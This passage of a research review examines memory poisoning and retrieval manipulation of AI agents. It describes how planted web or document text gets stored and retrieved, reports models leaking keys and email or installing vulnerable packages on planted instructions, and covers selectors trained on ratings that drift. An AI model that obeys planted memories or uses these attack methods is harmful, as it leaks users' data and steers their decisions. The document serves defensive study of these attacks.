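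To measure a passage's stance, Wu and Saxena start with several "anchor" passages that take different sides of the same question. They compute an embedding E(d) for each one and find the direction u, of length 1, along which the embeddings vary most. Since the topic is the same throughout, they expect that direction to capture the disagreement. A passage's *polarization score* is its position along u:

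PS(d) = u · E(d)

For example, if embeddings have two numbers and u = (0.6, 0.8), a passage at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and one at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Wu and Saxena define epistemic bias as the change the attack causes in the average score, either in the retrieved passages or in the answer. To validate the score, they had GPT-5.2 rate the stance of 350 passages on a seven-point scale. The rankings from the score and from GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.91.

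The attacker needs no knowledge of the topic. A language model writes eight passages with different viewpoints, and the attacker picks the one with the highest or lowest score. The model, instructed to keep to the facts, then writes ten variants that share the passage's stance but differ in evidence, framing and style. The attacker discards any variant whose score differs too much from the chosen passage's.

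Wu and Saxena tested this on 452 contested questions, using a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. For each question they injected 1, 5 or 10 passages leaning one way, then repeated the test with passages leaning the other way. The system always retrieved five passages. Without a defence, the injected passages often made up most of the five, and in the worst case almost no relevant ordinary passages remained.

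The answers moved in the same direction as the passages, much as they did when Kim and colleagues retrained the retriever. The shift grew with the number of injected passages.

For example, when asked whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, a model without the injected passages describes an established safety profile. With the passages, it calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that some experts are concerned about persistent fatigue and long-term side effects.

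Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1 all shifted by similar amounts, even with a prompt to think critically about the passages. The attack had less effect on two other datasets, whose narrower questions left less room for factual passages with an unusual stance.

Wu and Saxena's attacker adds passages to the store, while Kim and colleagues only selected from an untouched one. Wu and Saxena's results still show how a model responds to five one-sided passages in its context. A personal store with hundreds of records could easily contain five that lean the same way, and a biased selector would only have to find them.

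### What the defences cost

Wu and Saxena ran an automated fact-checker, WikiCheck, on both the injected passages and the ordinary ones. It was inconclusive for about 70% of the sentences in each group. Of the rest, it rated 73% to 79% of the injected sentences as supported, but only 63% of the ordinary ones. A filter that removed every refuted sentence would therefore remove a larger share of the ordinary passages than of the injected ones. The fact-checker makes errors because some sentences look false out of context, and its results don't prove that every injected sentence was true.

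They also tested three methods that rerank passages to include more perspectives. *MMR* (maximal marginal relevance) favours passages that are relevant to the question but unlike those already chosen. *SMART* also takes into account whether passages contradict one another. *BRRA* searches with several versions of the question's embedding, each with random noise added, and favours passages that appear repeatedly in the results.

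The paper's own filter, *BiasDef*, relies on the attacker needing passages that are both highly relevant and strongly slanted. It takes a larger pool of candidates and tries every cut-off in similarity to the question, comparing the polarization scores of the passages above each cut-off with those of the passages below. It then picks the cut-off where the two groups differ most, discards the passages above it, and returns the five most relevant of the rest.

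The table's middle column gives the worst ratio of the retrieval rate for injected passages to the rate for relevant ordinary passages. The last column compares retrieval of relevant passages under attack with their retrieval in the undefended system before the attack. The losses for BiasDef are calculated from its published scores.

| Method | Worst ratio of injected to relevant | Relevant passages lost under attack |
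|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98 | 15–98% |
| BRRA | 20 | 22–98% |
| SMART | 0.86 | 42–65% |
| MMR | 0.85 | 47–65% |
| BiasDef | 0.4 | 6–25% |

MMR and SMART kept the attack from taking over completely, but they lost around half of the useful passages. Choosing passages with varied wording is a poor defence here because the attacker deliberately varies everything except the stance. BiasDef did much better. It cut the average bias in the answers to less than a sixth of what it was without a defence, and removed every injected passage for over 70% of the questions.

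Even when nobody was attacking, BiasDef lowered the system's retrieval score for relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56 and added an average of 465 milliseconds per question. An attacker can make the injected passages harder to detect by making them less extreme, but this also reduces their influence.

Using the same filter on an agent's memory would be risky. BiasDef treats the most relevant records as suspect if their stance differs from the rest. It could therefore flag several notes in which the user insists on being asked before any purchase, and delete the rule the agent needs. It also cannot restore a record that a tampered selector left out, because an omission leaves no cluster of slanted text to find.

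### Why silence can give a sender away

Economists have studied a more hopeful possibility, that the reader works out that someone has selected the evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number but may not lie about it. If the label promises at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the true number.

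Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can tell when the salesman withholds any data, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to the decision.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N observations, much like a model that sees only the k memories a selector picks. In one equilibrium, the salesman always shows the k most favourable observations, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. Full disclosure is no longer possible, but the buyer understands how the salesman chose what to show.

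Suppose the purchasing agent has made N earlier purchases without asking. Each one left a record of either thanks or a complaint. A user who minds such purchases still thanks the agent 40% of the time, and a user who doesn't mind thanks it 80% of the time. The agent starts out assuming a 50% chance that its user minds. Its selector then returns two records, both thanks.

If the selector had picked the records at random, each one would halve the odds that the user minds (0.4 / 0.8). The odds would fall to 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20. But if the selector shows thanks whenever it can, the two records prove only that the store contains at least two of them. With N = 6, the chance of that is 0.767 for a user who minds and 0.998 for one who doesn't, so

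P(minds) = 0.767 / (0.767 + 0.998) = 0.43

The right conclusion from the same two records depends on how many others there were to choose from:

| Records in the store (N) | P(minds) if chosen at random | P(minds) if chosen to show thanks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

An agent that asks first whenever this probability is above 0.3 would buy the monitor without asking if it took the records at face value, but would ask if it knew about the selector and the six records. If there were 20 records instead of six, the two notes of thanks would provide almost no evidence.

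A sceptical agent still can't recover what the selector hid. If the other four of the six records were complaints, an agent that saw all six would put the probability at 0.95. The sceptical agent puts it at only 0.43, which in this case is enough for it to ask.

### Persuading a reader who knows the rules

Selected evidence can sway even a reader who fully understands how it was selected. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, the judge sees that choice, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the result in full.

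With no investigation, the judge always acquits. With a perfect one, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. It then points to guilt in

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge is exactly indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge then convicts. The conviction rate is 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

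The judge's beliefs are still right on average, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The judge also reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as by acquitting everyone. The prosecutor gains by arranging the evidence so that it just crosses the judge's threshold as often as possible.

The purchasing agent would be in the judge's position if it bought whenever it was at least 50% sure that the user would approve. The designer of its selector could then use the prosecutor's method to increase the number of purchases the user didn't ask for, even if the agent knew the design. The designer would have to commit to a rule in advance. Someone with live control of the selector could hide a result after seeing it, which Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't do.

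### What an agent knows about its own memory

Grossman's and Milgrom's buyers are protected by what they know about the sender. An agent reading its own memory usually knows much less.

They know the sender's aim, which is to sell. Retrieved memories, by contrast, typically enter a context as a block of text with nothing to indicate who might have wanted them there. A block from a tampered selector can look just like one from an ordinary similarity search, which has no aim. Suspicion alone helps a little. In the example with six records, an agent that thought a random selector and a biased one equally likely would put the probability at 0.36. But to calculate this, it would have to know the direction of the bias, and a real attacker might prefer a particular brand or want the agent to stop buying altogether.

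The buyers also know a lot about what the sender could have shown. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the reader doesn't know what evidence the sender has, but both sides know which messages each possible body of evidence would allow. Milgrom's buyer also knows how many pieces of data there are, whereas an agent that sees two memories may not know whether the store holds two on the subject or two hundred. A harness could easily supply the total number of records, but the agent in the example would need the number of records about unasked purchases. A model that issues its own searches can at least look for complaints, provided the search tool doesn't hide them.

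Finally, they know *that the sender withheld something*. Milgrom notes that this is a strong assumption, because it amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A top-k selector presents the opposite difficulty. It always withholds almost the whole store because the context has limited room, so the agent learns nothing from the fact that something is missing. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), disclosing evidence has a cost that only the sender observes, so a reader can't be sure whether silence means bad news or a high cost.

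Grossman's seller discloses the number of apples because buyers would otherwise assume the worst. A fixed ranking formula, however, will not retrieve more complaints just because the model discounts the memories it receives. The theory also rules out lies, but a memory store may contain planted records and faulty summaries. So the reasoning that protects a sceptical buyer mostly fails for an agent, unless its developers supply the missing knowledge.

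### Do models discount selected evidence?

People often fail to account for how their information was selected, even when they have what they need to do so. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke in which most participants either ignored the selection completely or corrected for it fully. The paper suggests that people are most likely to neglect selection when nothing in the data reminds them that someone selected it. Retrieved memories seldom include such a reminder.

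Some models can reason about a strategic sender when the situation is spelled out. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested five models in persuasion games with known solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, matched the theory closely enough to pass. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) uses *motivational vigilance* to mean adjusting how much one believes a speaker based on the speaker's trustworthiness and incentives. It interprets several known failures of language models, including sycophancy, as a lack of this vigilance.

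Hu, He and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of true but misleading evidence in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They used 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. For each rumour, one model gathered true fragments, another arranged them into a series of posts, and a third checked them against the source records. The posts never presented the rumour as an established fact. Models from four families summarised the posts before seeing the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it.

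Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the posts mentioned that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, which neither fact establishes. In another, reports about hostages in a Sydney café included a count of 13 people, and the model took this to be the number of hostages.

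Acceptance depended on how the posts were arranged as well as on their truth. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, it was 77.0% with the full procedure but 26.8% when a single model prepared the posts from one prompt. The experiment therefore tests selection, order and wording together, and a selector that can only choose among existing records would probably have less effect.

Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five copies of a model voted, and when another model reviewed their reports alongside the original posts. All the models had the same one-sided evidence, so their agreement added no new information.

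Hu and colleagues also measured how far each post, shown alone, raised belief in the rumour. Deleting the strongest post from the full series lowered belief more than deleting one at random. Moving it into ordinary news coverage did not consistently raise belief, so its effect depended on what it was shown with. In invented worlds where the researchers knew all the facts, valid evidence produced the same patterns, so a developer can't identify a misleading memory by its large influence alone.

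These models were not told how the posts were chosen, so the experiment does not show whether they would have allowed for the selection. A direct test could use the two notes of thanks, telling one group of models that the selector picked them at random from six and another group that it showed thanks whenever possible. A model that corrected fully would move from 0.20 to 0.43.

Some evidence suggests that models can reach one-sided verdicts even when they know of evidence on the other side. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. All the claims of interest had conflicting evidence, and the models could answer that it conflicted. When they chose one side instead, their own lists usually contained evidence for the other. This was less common in two open-weight models, at 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. A selector that includes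 one complaint for balance might therefore change an agent's decision less than hoped.

Hu and colleagues had more success with a separate check on the reasoning. Their monitor first labels each post as direct support for the claim or as support that needs an extra assumption. It then removes the assumptions and checks whether any support is left. When four models received the result, their decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate, though the posts were unchanged. The monitor can catch an agent that infers from "she praised speed" that it may spend without asking. It would miss the problem if the selector returned an old note in which she permitted a similar purchase but omitted a later note withdrawing that permission, because the old note directly supports the claim that she gave permission.

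## How attackers get a chosen memory retrieved and acted on

Most attackers don't control an agent's selector. They can only put text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. For the text to influence the agent later, the memory system has to save it, the selector, which nobody has tampered with, has to pick it, and the model has to act on it. A supplier could try this on the purchasing agent by placing a false approval on a product page.

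### Three probabilities, multiplied

For one planted record and one later request, the probability of success is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

Each factor covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, so the formula is exact even if the stages are not independent.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three factors. Their attacker controls one document that a user shares with an assistant, but can't see the assistant's memory, its standing instructions or any later conversation. The attacker uses the document to try to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a rule about where to upload files. In a new session without the document, a small language model acts as the selector and picks the memories that seem relevant to the request.

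In one group of 100 cases, the attacker wanted to influence a conversation, and the user's later request was on a related subject. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory every time, the selector retrieved it in 95 cases, and the answers reflected it in 58:

1.000 × 0.950 × 0.611 = 0.580

In another 100 cases, the later request was unrelated. GPT-5.5 again saved every false memory, but the selector retrieved only five of them and none affected the answer:

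1.000 × 0.050 × 0 = 0

The storage rate was 100% in both groups, while the success rate was 58% in one and zero in the other.

A high rate of action can mislead in the same way. The next table covers goals that required the agent to use its tools, such as sending data somewhere. Every column except the last is for related requests.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved if stored | Acted on if retrieved | Overall | Overall, unrelated requests |
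|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 90% | 86% | 63% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79% | 99% | 83% | 65% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 97% | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83% | 98% | 82% | 66% | 3% |

The paper's headline figure is that retrieved memories led to the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. This figure comes from a test, separate from the full attack, that gave every model the false memories, including those it would not have saved itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60% in that test. In the full attack, only three of 100 false memories got through, and Sonnet acted on all three, for a success rate of 3%.

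A stored record also gets more than one chance. If the system stores it with probability s, and each later request then succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n requests is

s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

provided the requests are independent. Suppose s is 0.5 and q is 0.1 for the purchasing agent. The attack then has a 5% chance of working on the next order and a 33% chance of working at least once in ten orders. However many orders follow, the chance never exceeds 50%, because half the time there is no record to retrieve.

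*MemoryDojo*, the poisoning benchmark by Yang and colleagues, shows the same build-up in practice. In one of its tests, agents using the memory system Memora followed a planted instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.2% of runs, which averaged about 22 tasks each.

### From fake profiles to ordinary conversations

Planting entries to influence a ranking is older than language models. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, studied attackers who create fake user profiles so that a recommender system will promote or bury a product. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) applied a similar idea to RAG by adding a few documents to the collection. It sets two conditions for a planted document: the retriever must return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).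 It has no separate storage condition because the attacker's documents enter the collection unchanged.

*AgentPoison* (2024) attacks agents by planting records that have no effect until a request contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. This requires direct access to the memory store, as Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, and few outsiders have that access. *MINJA* (2025) removed this requirement by planting records through ordinary queries. But it needs a separate text for each question it targets, according to *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

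Both attacks assume that the store keeps text more or less as it arrives, whereas many memory systems now extract short facts and rewrite them. Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on a store that saves text verbatim and on three systems that rewrite it. Each agent started with 2,000 harmless records. The table shows how often a personal assistant's answer followed the planted record:

| Attack | Verbatim store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
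|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

The rewriting often dropped the trigger, changed its wording or saved it apart from the rest of the record. MemPoison is the paper's own attack, designed for systems that do this rewriting. The comparison may favor MemPoison because the researchers had to adapt AgentPoison to work through conversation. MemPoison's success rates also apply only to requests that contain the trigger, so the attacker must also get the trigger into a request.

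The same experiment included a plain false record with no trigger. Across three kinds of assistant, the rewriting systems stored this record 87% to 100% of the time, but it never ranked first for a test request and never changed an answer, presumably because the test requests were unrelated to it.

### What gets into the store

In the 2026 studies, storage rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on how the attacker words the text, which model reads it, and which part of the system decides what to save.

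Pulipaka and colleagues tried 700 combinations of a document and a goal. When they hid the false memory in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved it in 4.2% of the cases meant to influence conversation. That rose to 99.8% after an automated search for more effective wording. The rate fell to 75.0% when a separate memory manager decided what to keep, because the false memory then had to get past two models. The manager lowered the rate more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 64.2% to 13.6%.

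Even when Sonnet managed its own memory, it saved memories that would change its use of tools in only 6.5% of cases. It often told the user that the document contained an instruction it would not follow. The other models usually answered the user's question without warning them about the instruction.

The harness also affected the results, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites, where they worked in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude with Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 25 on Kimi. This confirms that deployed products are vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers had picked attacks that already worked.

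By contrast, *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is hard to use outside content to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite its own memory files. This conflicts only partly with the findings of Pulipaka's team, whose simple attacks on GPT and Claude models also mostly failed. Gadgil's team made only exploratory attempts, and they attacked a different target. Coding agents seem to guard a file of standing instructions more closely than an assistant guards its list of facts about a user.

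Two agents running on the same model can also differ in how often they store planted text. Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and another open-source agent, HERMES, on a benchmark of 3,240 cases called MPBench, using GPT-OSS-120B for both. The attacker could plant text only in material the agent handled during its work. On average, OpenClaw stored the planted instruction in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. The gap was widest for false statements written to look like ordinary knowledge, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to HERMES's looser rules about what to save. They call these figures attack success rates, although the figures measure only storage.

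### What brings the record back

After storing a planted instruction, HERMES followed it in a later session 65% of the time and OpenClaw 17% of the time. These figures count cases where the agent both retrieved the instruction and acted on it. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's model has to decide to search its memory. The agents also differ in other ways, so this difference may not explain the whole gap.

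Multiplying the share of instructions stored by the share of those later followed for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The attack that OpenClaw stored most often was only slightly more successful than some others. OpenClaw stored 68% of instructions designed to take effect after a routine reply from the user but followed only 14% of those, an overall success rate of 9%. It stored 18% of direct commands and followed 44% of those, an overall rate of 8%.

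When memories compete for a place in the context, their similarity to the request matters most. In Pulipaka and colleagues' main tests, the language model acting as selector retrieved 90% to 98% of false memories for related requests and 3% to 18% for unrelated ones. The researchers also tried an ordinary embedding search over 40 to 60 memories, which always returns the k most similar memories, even if none is relevant. For conversational goals and unrelated requests, it retrieved the false memory 34% to 44% of the time with k = 15, but only 3% to 6% with k = 5. For goals involving tools, it did so at least 98% of the time with either setting, because those memories resembled almost any request for an agent to do something.

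The researchers estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro would carry out the attacker's action on 27.5% of unrelated requests with embedding search, compared with 5% when the language model chooses which memories to retrieve. The higher figure is probably an overestimate, because it is based on the 41.7% action rate from the 12 unrelated requests for which the language model retrieved the attacker's memory. Those requests were probably more relevant to the memory than most. When Gemini had every stored memory in its context, it carried out the action on only 10.6% of unrelated requests. Using that rate lowers the estimate to 7%.

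Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. An attacker's instruction appears once, in a tool result during the first task, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks. In the table, "retrieved" is the share of all later tasks in which the instruction came back, so a failure to store the instruction lowers this figure. For the tuned attack, another model repeatedly revised the wording after test runs on each memory system.

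| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Followed if retrieved | Followed in later tasks | Followed in later tasks, tuned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 44% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 30% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 9% |

Four systems stored nearly all the instructions but retrieved them at very different rates. In one banking run, Graphiti had kept the attacker's exact text, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, and these left out the instruction.

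Tuning mainly made agents more likely to follow the planted instruction once they had retrieved it. For Letta, retrieval rose only from 65% to 72%, while the share of retrieved instructions it followed rose from 24% to 64%. Competition from harmless memories weakened the attack. When the agents began with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory, Letta retrieved the planted instruction in 8% of later tasks and never followed it.

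An agent that obeys the instruction may also copy it by saving a record of having done so. The selector can then retrieve that copy too, and deleting the original record would not remove it. With the tuned attack, such later copies were present in 63% of A-MEM's retrievals of the instruction and 54% of Letta's.

Some attacks target the ranking of documents. *FlippedRAG* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can query a RAG system as often as they like and edit a few documents in its collection, but can't inspect or change its retriever. The attacker picks documents that already take the desired side of a controversy and edits them to rank higher, whereas Epistemic Bias Injection adds newly written passages. Across four subject areas, FlippedRAG shifted the opinions in the system's answers by 50% on average in the chosen direction, and shifted users' views by 20%. *Topic-FlipRAG*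 (2025) has the same aim but targets many related questions on a topic.

### Retrieved but not obeyed

A model can have a planted instruction in its context and still not follow it. In MemoryDojo, agents ignored the untuned instruction in more than three-quarters of the tasks in which it was retrieved. Two other studies make retrieval almost certain to examine what the model does next.

Gadgil and colleagues placed instructions directly in the memory files of a fictional software engineer. They assumed the attacker had already managed to get instructions into these files, perhaps because the user had copied someone else's configuration. One instruction was to add code that would expose the user's private key, another was to install a version of a software package with known vulnerabilities, and a third was to recommend a particular credit card. The user then asked for ordinary work or advice.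 The table shows how many times in ten trials the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Model | Expose the key | Install the package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Results within a column differ greatly between models, and no model resisted all three attacks. The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never exposed the key but usually installed the package. Installing it looked like routine preparation.

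GPT-5.2's zero for the package is only partly reassuring, because the model treated the instruction as genuine but left the installation to the user. It also copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads at the start of every session.

Refusing an instruction doesn't remove it either. Opus 4.7 recognised the credit-card rule as an attack, ignored it and asked the user whether to delete it. The rule was still in the file at the end of nine out of ten three-session runs. A more compliant model could still follow it in a later session.

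Past compliance can make a model less careful. In the three-session runs, Haiku 4.5 added the key-exposing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten final sessions. By the final session, the project often already contained key-exposing code from the first, and Haiku followed that precedent. Xiong and colleagues found similar experience-following in agents that retrieve their own past work.

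*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) shows that a model may also fail to act because it has no opportunity. Leong tested 29 hosted versions of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attacker could add documents to a collection that the agent searched, but could not alter the agent's memory or instructions directly. One document, written to look like a compliance memo, contained an instruction to forward outgoing email to an outside address. The collection held only three documents, so the agent was almost certain to find the memo. After two sessions of unrelated work, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

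Seven of the 29 leaked the email in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more did so less often. GPT-5.4 stored the instruction but leaked nothing in 40 runs. It sent almost no email at all in those runs, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs. With the same change, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 0 leaks in 40 runs to 5 in 20, and Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0 in 40 to 6 in 20.

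Differences in how often agents had an opportunity to act on a memory probably also explain much of the gap between the headline rates. Pulipaka and colleagues found that agents acted on 60% to 89% of the false memories they retrieved, while agents in MemoryDojo followed 14% to 24% of untuned instructions. The higher range comes from requests chosen to be related to the memory, and on unrelated requests the same agents acted on only 6% to 17%. MemoryDojo counts every later task, including many that gave the agent little occasion to do what the attacker wanted, so its rate should fall between those for related and unrelated requests.

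Some goals are also hard to plant in an agent's memory but are often acted on once there. GPT-5.5 with a separate memory manager stored 8% of Pulipaka's false memories about sending out private data, compared with 35% of those meant to sabotage the user's work. When the researchers supplied the memories directly, GPT-5.5 acted on 51% of those about private data and 42% of those about sabotage. A developer who tested only whether false memories get stored would think leaks of private data were the lesser problem.

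### Companies that ask to be remembered

Companies have already begun using the technique commercially. In a report on what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning", Microsoft (2026) describes a 60-day review of AI-related links in email traffic. Its security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

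Companies usually put the prompts behind a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites. Clicking it opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or cite it in future. Some prompts included whole passages of advertising copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add such buttons to a website, one of them marketed as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a site to rank higher in search results.

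A prefilled request avoids one safeguard that works against instructions in documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to save false memories because the instruction came from a file rather than the user. A prefilled request arrives as if the user had typed it, so the assistant has less reason to be suspicious.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how often assistants saved the requests, retrieved them later or changed a recommendation. It notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred.

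Laboratory results suggest that how often an agent acts on a retrieved memory would vary widely by model. GPT-5.5 recommended the planted credit card in all of Gadgil's trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. In Pulipaka's tests, which supplied the false memories directly, a planted preference for a product or brand influenced between 20% of answers (GPT-5.4) and 51% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Half of the requests used to test these preferences were unrelated to the memory. A company could profit even at much lower rates if thousands of people clicked its button.

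### What the attacks changed

The word "success" covers very different outcomes in these studies. The table sorts the main ones by what changed.

| What changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and answers | Replies from personal, medical and financial assistants with rewriting memory systems (Wang and colleagues) | 77–95% of requests containing the trigger |
| Actions | Sending email to an outside address (Leong) | At least 9 runs in 10 for 7 of 29 models |
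| Recommendations | Promoting a credit card (Gadgil and colleagues) | 0 to 10 trials in 10, depending on the model |
| Opinions | Answers to controversial questions (Chen and colleagues) | An average shift of 50% in the chosen direction |
| Lasting priorities | No direct test | – |

None of these experiments measured whether an attack gave an agent lasting new priorities. MemoryDojo comes closest, since some of its runs continue for up to 60 tasks. In four of the five memory systems, agents sometimes followed the planted instruction in a different kind of work than it was written for. But the benchmark counts how often an agent carries out one instruction, and an agent that forwards every invoice for a month may just believe that the user wants this. To test whether its priorities had changed, a researcher could correct that belief and then check whether the agent still took more risks with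 private data.

Pulipaka and colleagues think false memories work best when the model treats them as useful background, such as a user's preference or a requirement of the job. Invented personal details, such as a health condition or a religious practice, influenced 40% of answers on average, compared with 28% for memories meant to align answers with a particular belief. Both kinds could work by changing the model's information about the user, without changing how it weighs competing aims.

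The results for unrelated requests also favour this explanation. If a planted memory had changed an agent's general priorities, it should have had some effect on conversations about other subjects. Even when the false memory was in the context of those conversations, it influenced no answers from GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 and at most 6% of answers from any other model.

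## What happens when the ranking is trained on results

A selector can come to favour the wrong memories even without an attacker. Some developers now tune selectors on results, such as correct answers or user ratings, which promotes whichever memories raise the score. If users give slightly better ratings to an agent that buys at once than to one that asks first, training can push the memory "ask her before spending" down the ranking. The agent could then stop asking, even though every record is still true and nobody intended the change.

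### Three optimisers

An optimiser is any process that keeps adjusting something to get more of a certain result. At least three can act on an agent's memories:

| Optimiser | What it adjusts | What guides the adjustment | Intent to mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Text that the agent will read | Whether the agent does what the attacker wants | Yes |
| Trained selector | Which stored memories enter the context | A measured result, such as a rating | None |
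| The agent itself | The notes it writes and the searches it runs | The model's disposition and its current context | Not necessarily |

When a trained selector steers an agent, it may not leave the kind of evidence an attacker usually does, such as a planted record or an oddly worded document. The records are genuine and the code runs as designed, so an investigator would have to notice a pattern in what the selector returns. An attacker could also manipulate a trained selector by submitting fake ratings, much as others once used fake profiles against recommender systems.

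An agent influences its own memories whenever it writes notes or runs its own searches. Betley and colleagues found that models' estimates leaned towards outcomes the models favoured. A similar preference might slant a search query or a summary, though they didn't test this. An agent that writes memories for later instances of itself could also pass on aims that nobody gave it.

### How a ranker can gain by changing its audience

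Most of the theory comes from recommender systems, which companies trained on clicks long before anyone trained a memory selector. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news site that scores its ranker on how well it predicts clicks. The ranker can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing the readers to make them easier to predict. Readers with unusual tastes may leave the site, and those who stay may change their interests.

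Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that a system changes the distribution of its own inputs. The shift can be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm changes the data it receives by making collisions rarer.

They separate the existence of an incentive from a system's ability to learn it. To test the second, they used a game in which a learner chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect, with the reward

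reward = (1 if it cooperated last round) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner earns 0 per round if it always cooperates and −½ if it always defects. But a learner trained only on the current round's reward should defect, because cooperating always lowers that reward. In this test, cooperation stands for giving up any current reward to change the future, as a ranker might do to reshape its readers, so a learner passes by defecting.

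Simple one-step learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each one still optimised only the current round. The outer loop had favoured learners that happened to benefit from their own past cooperation.

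One-step Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, failed in three of five runs even without an outer loop. It mostly repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the benefit of having cooperated the time before. It attributed that benefit to the current action, and so cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

In a simulated news feed, the outer loop made the ranker accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing an article always increases interest in its topic, so some change was inevitable. The outer loop caused extra change only when the ranker's accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that a weak ranker may not learn well enough to exploit its readers.

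#### What the shift is worth to a ranker

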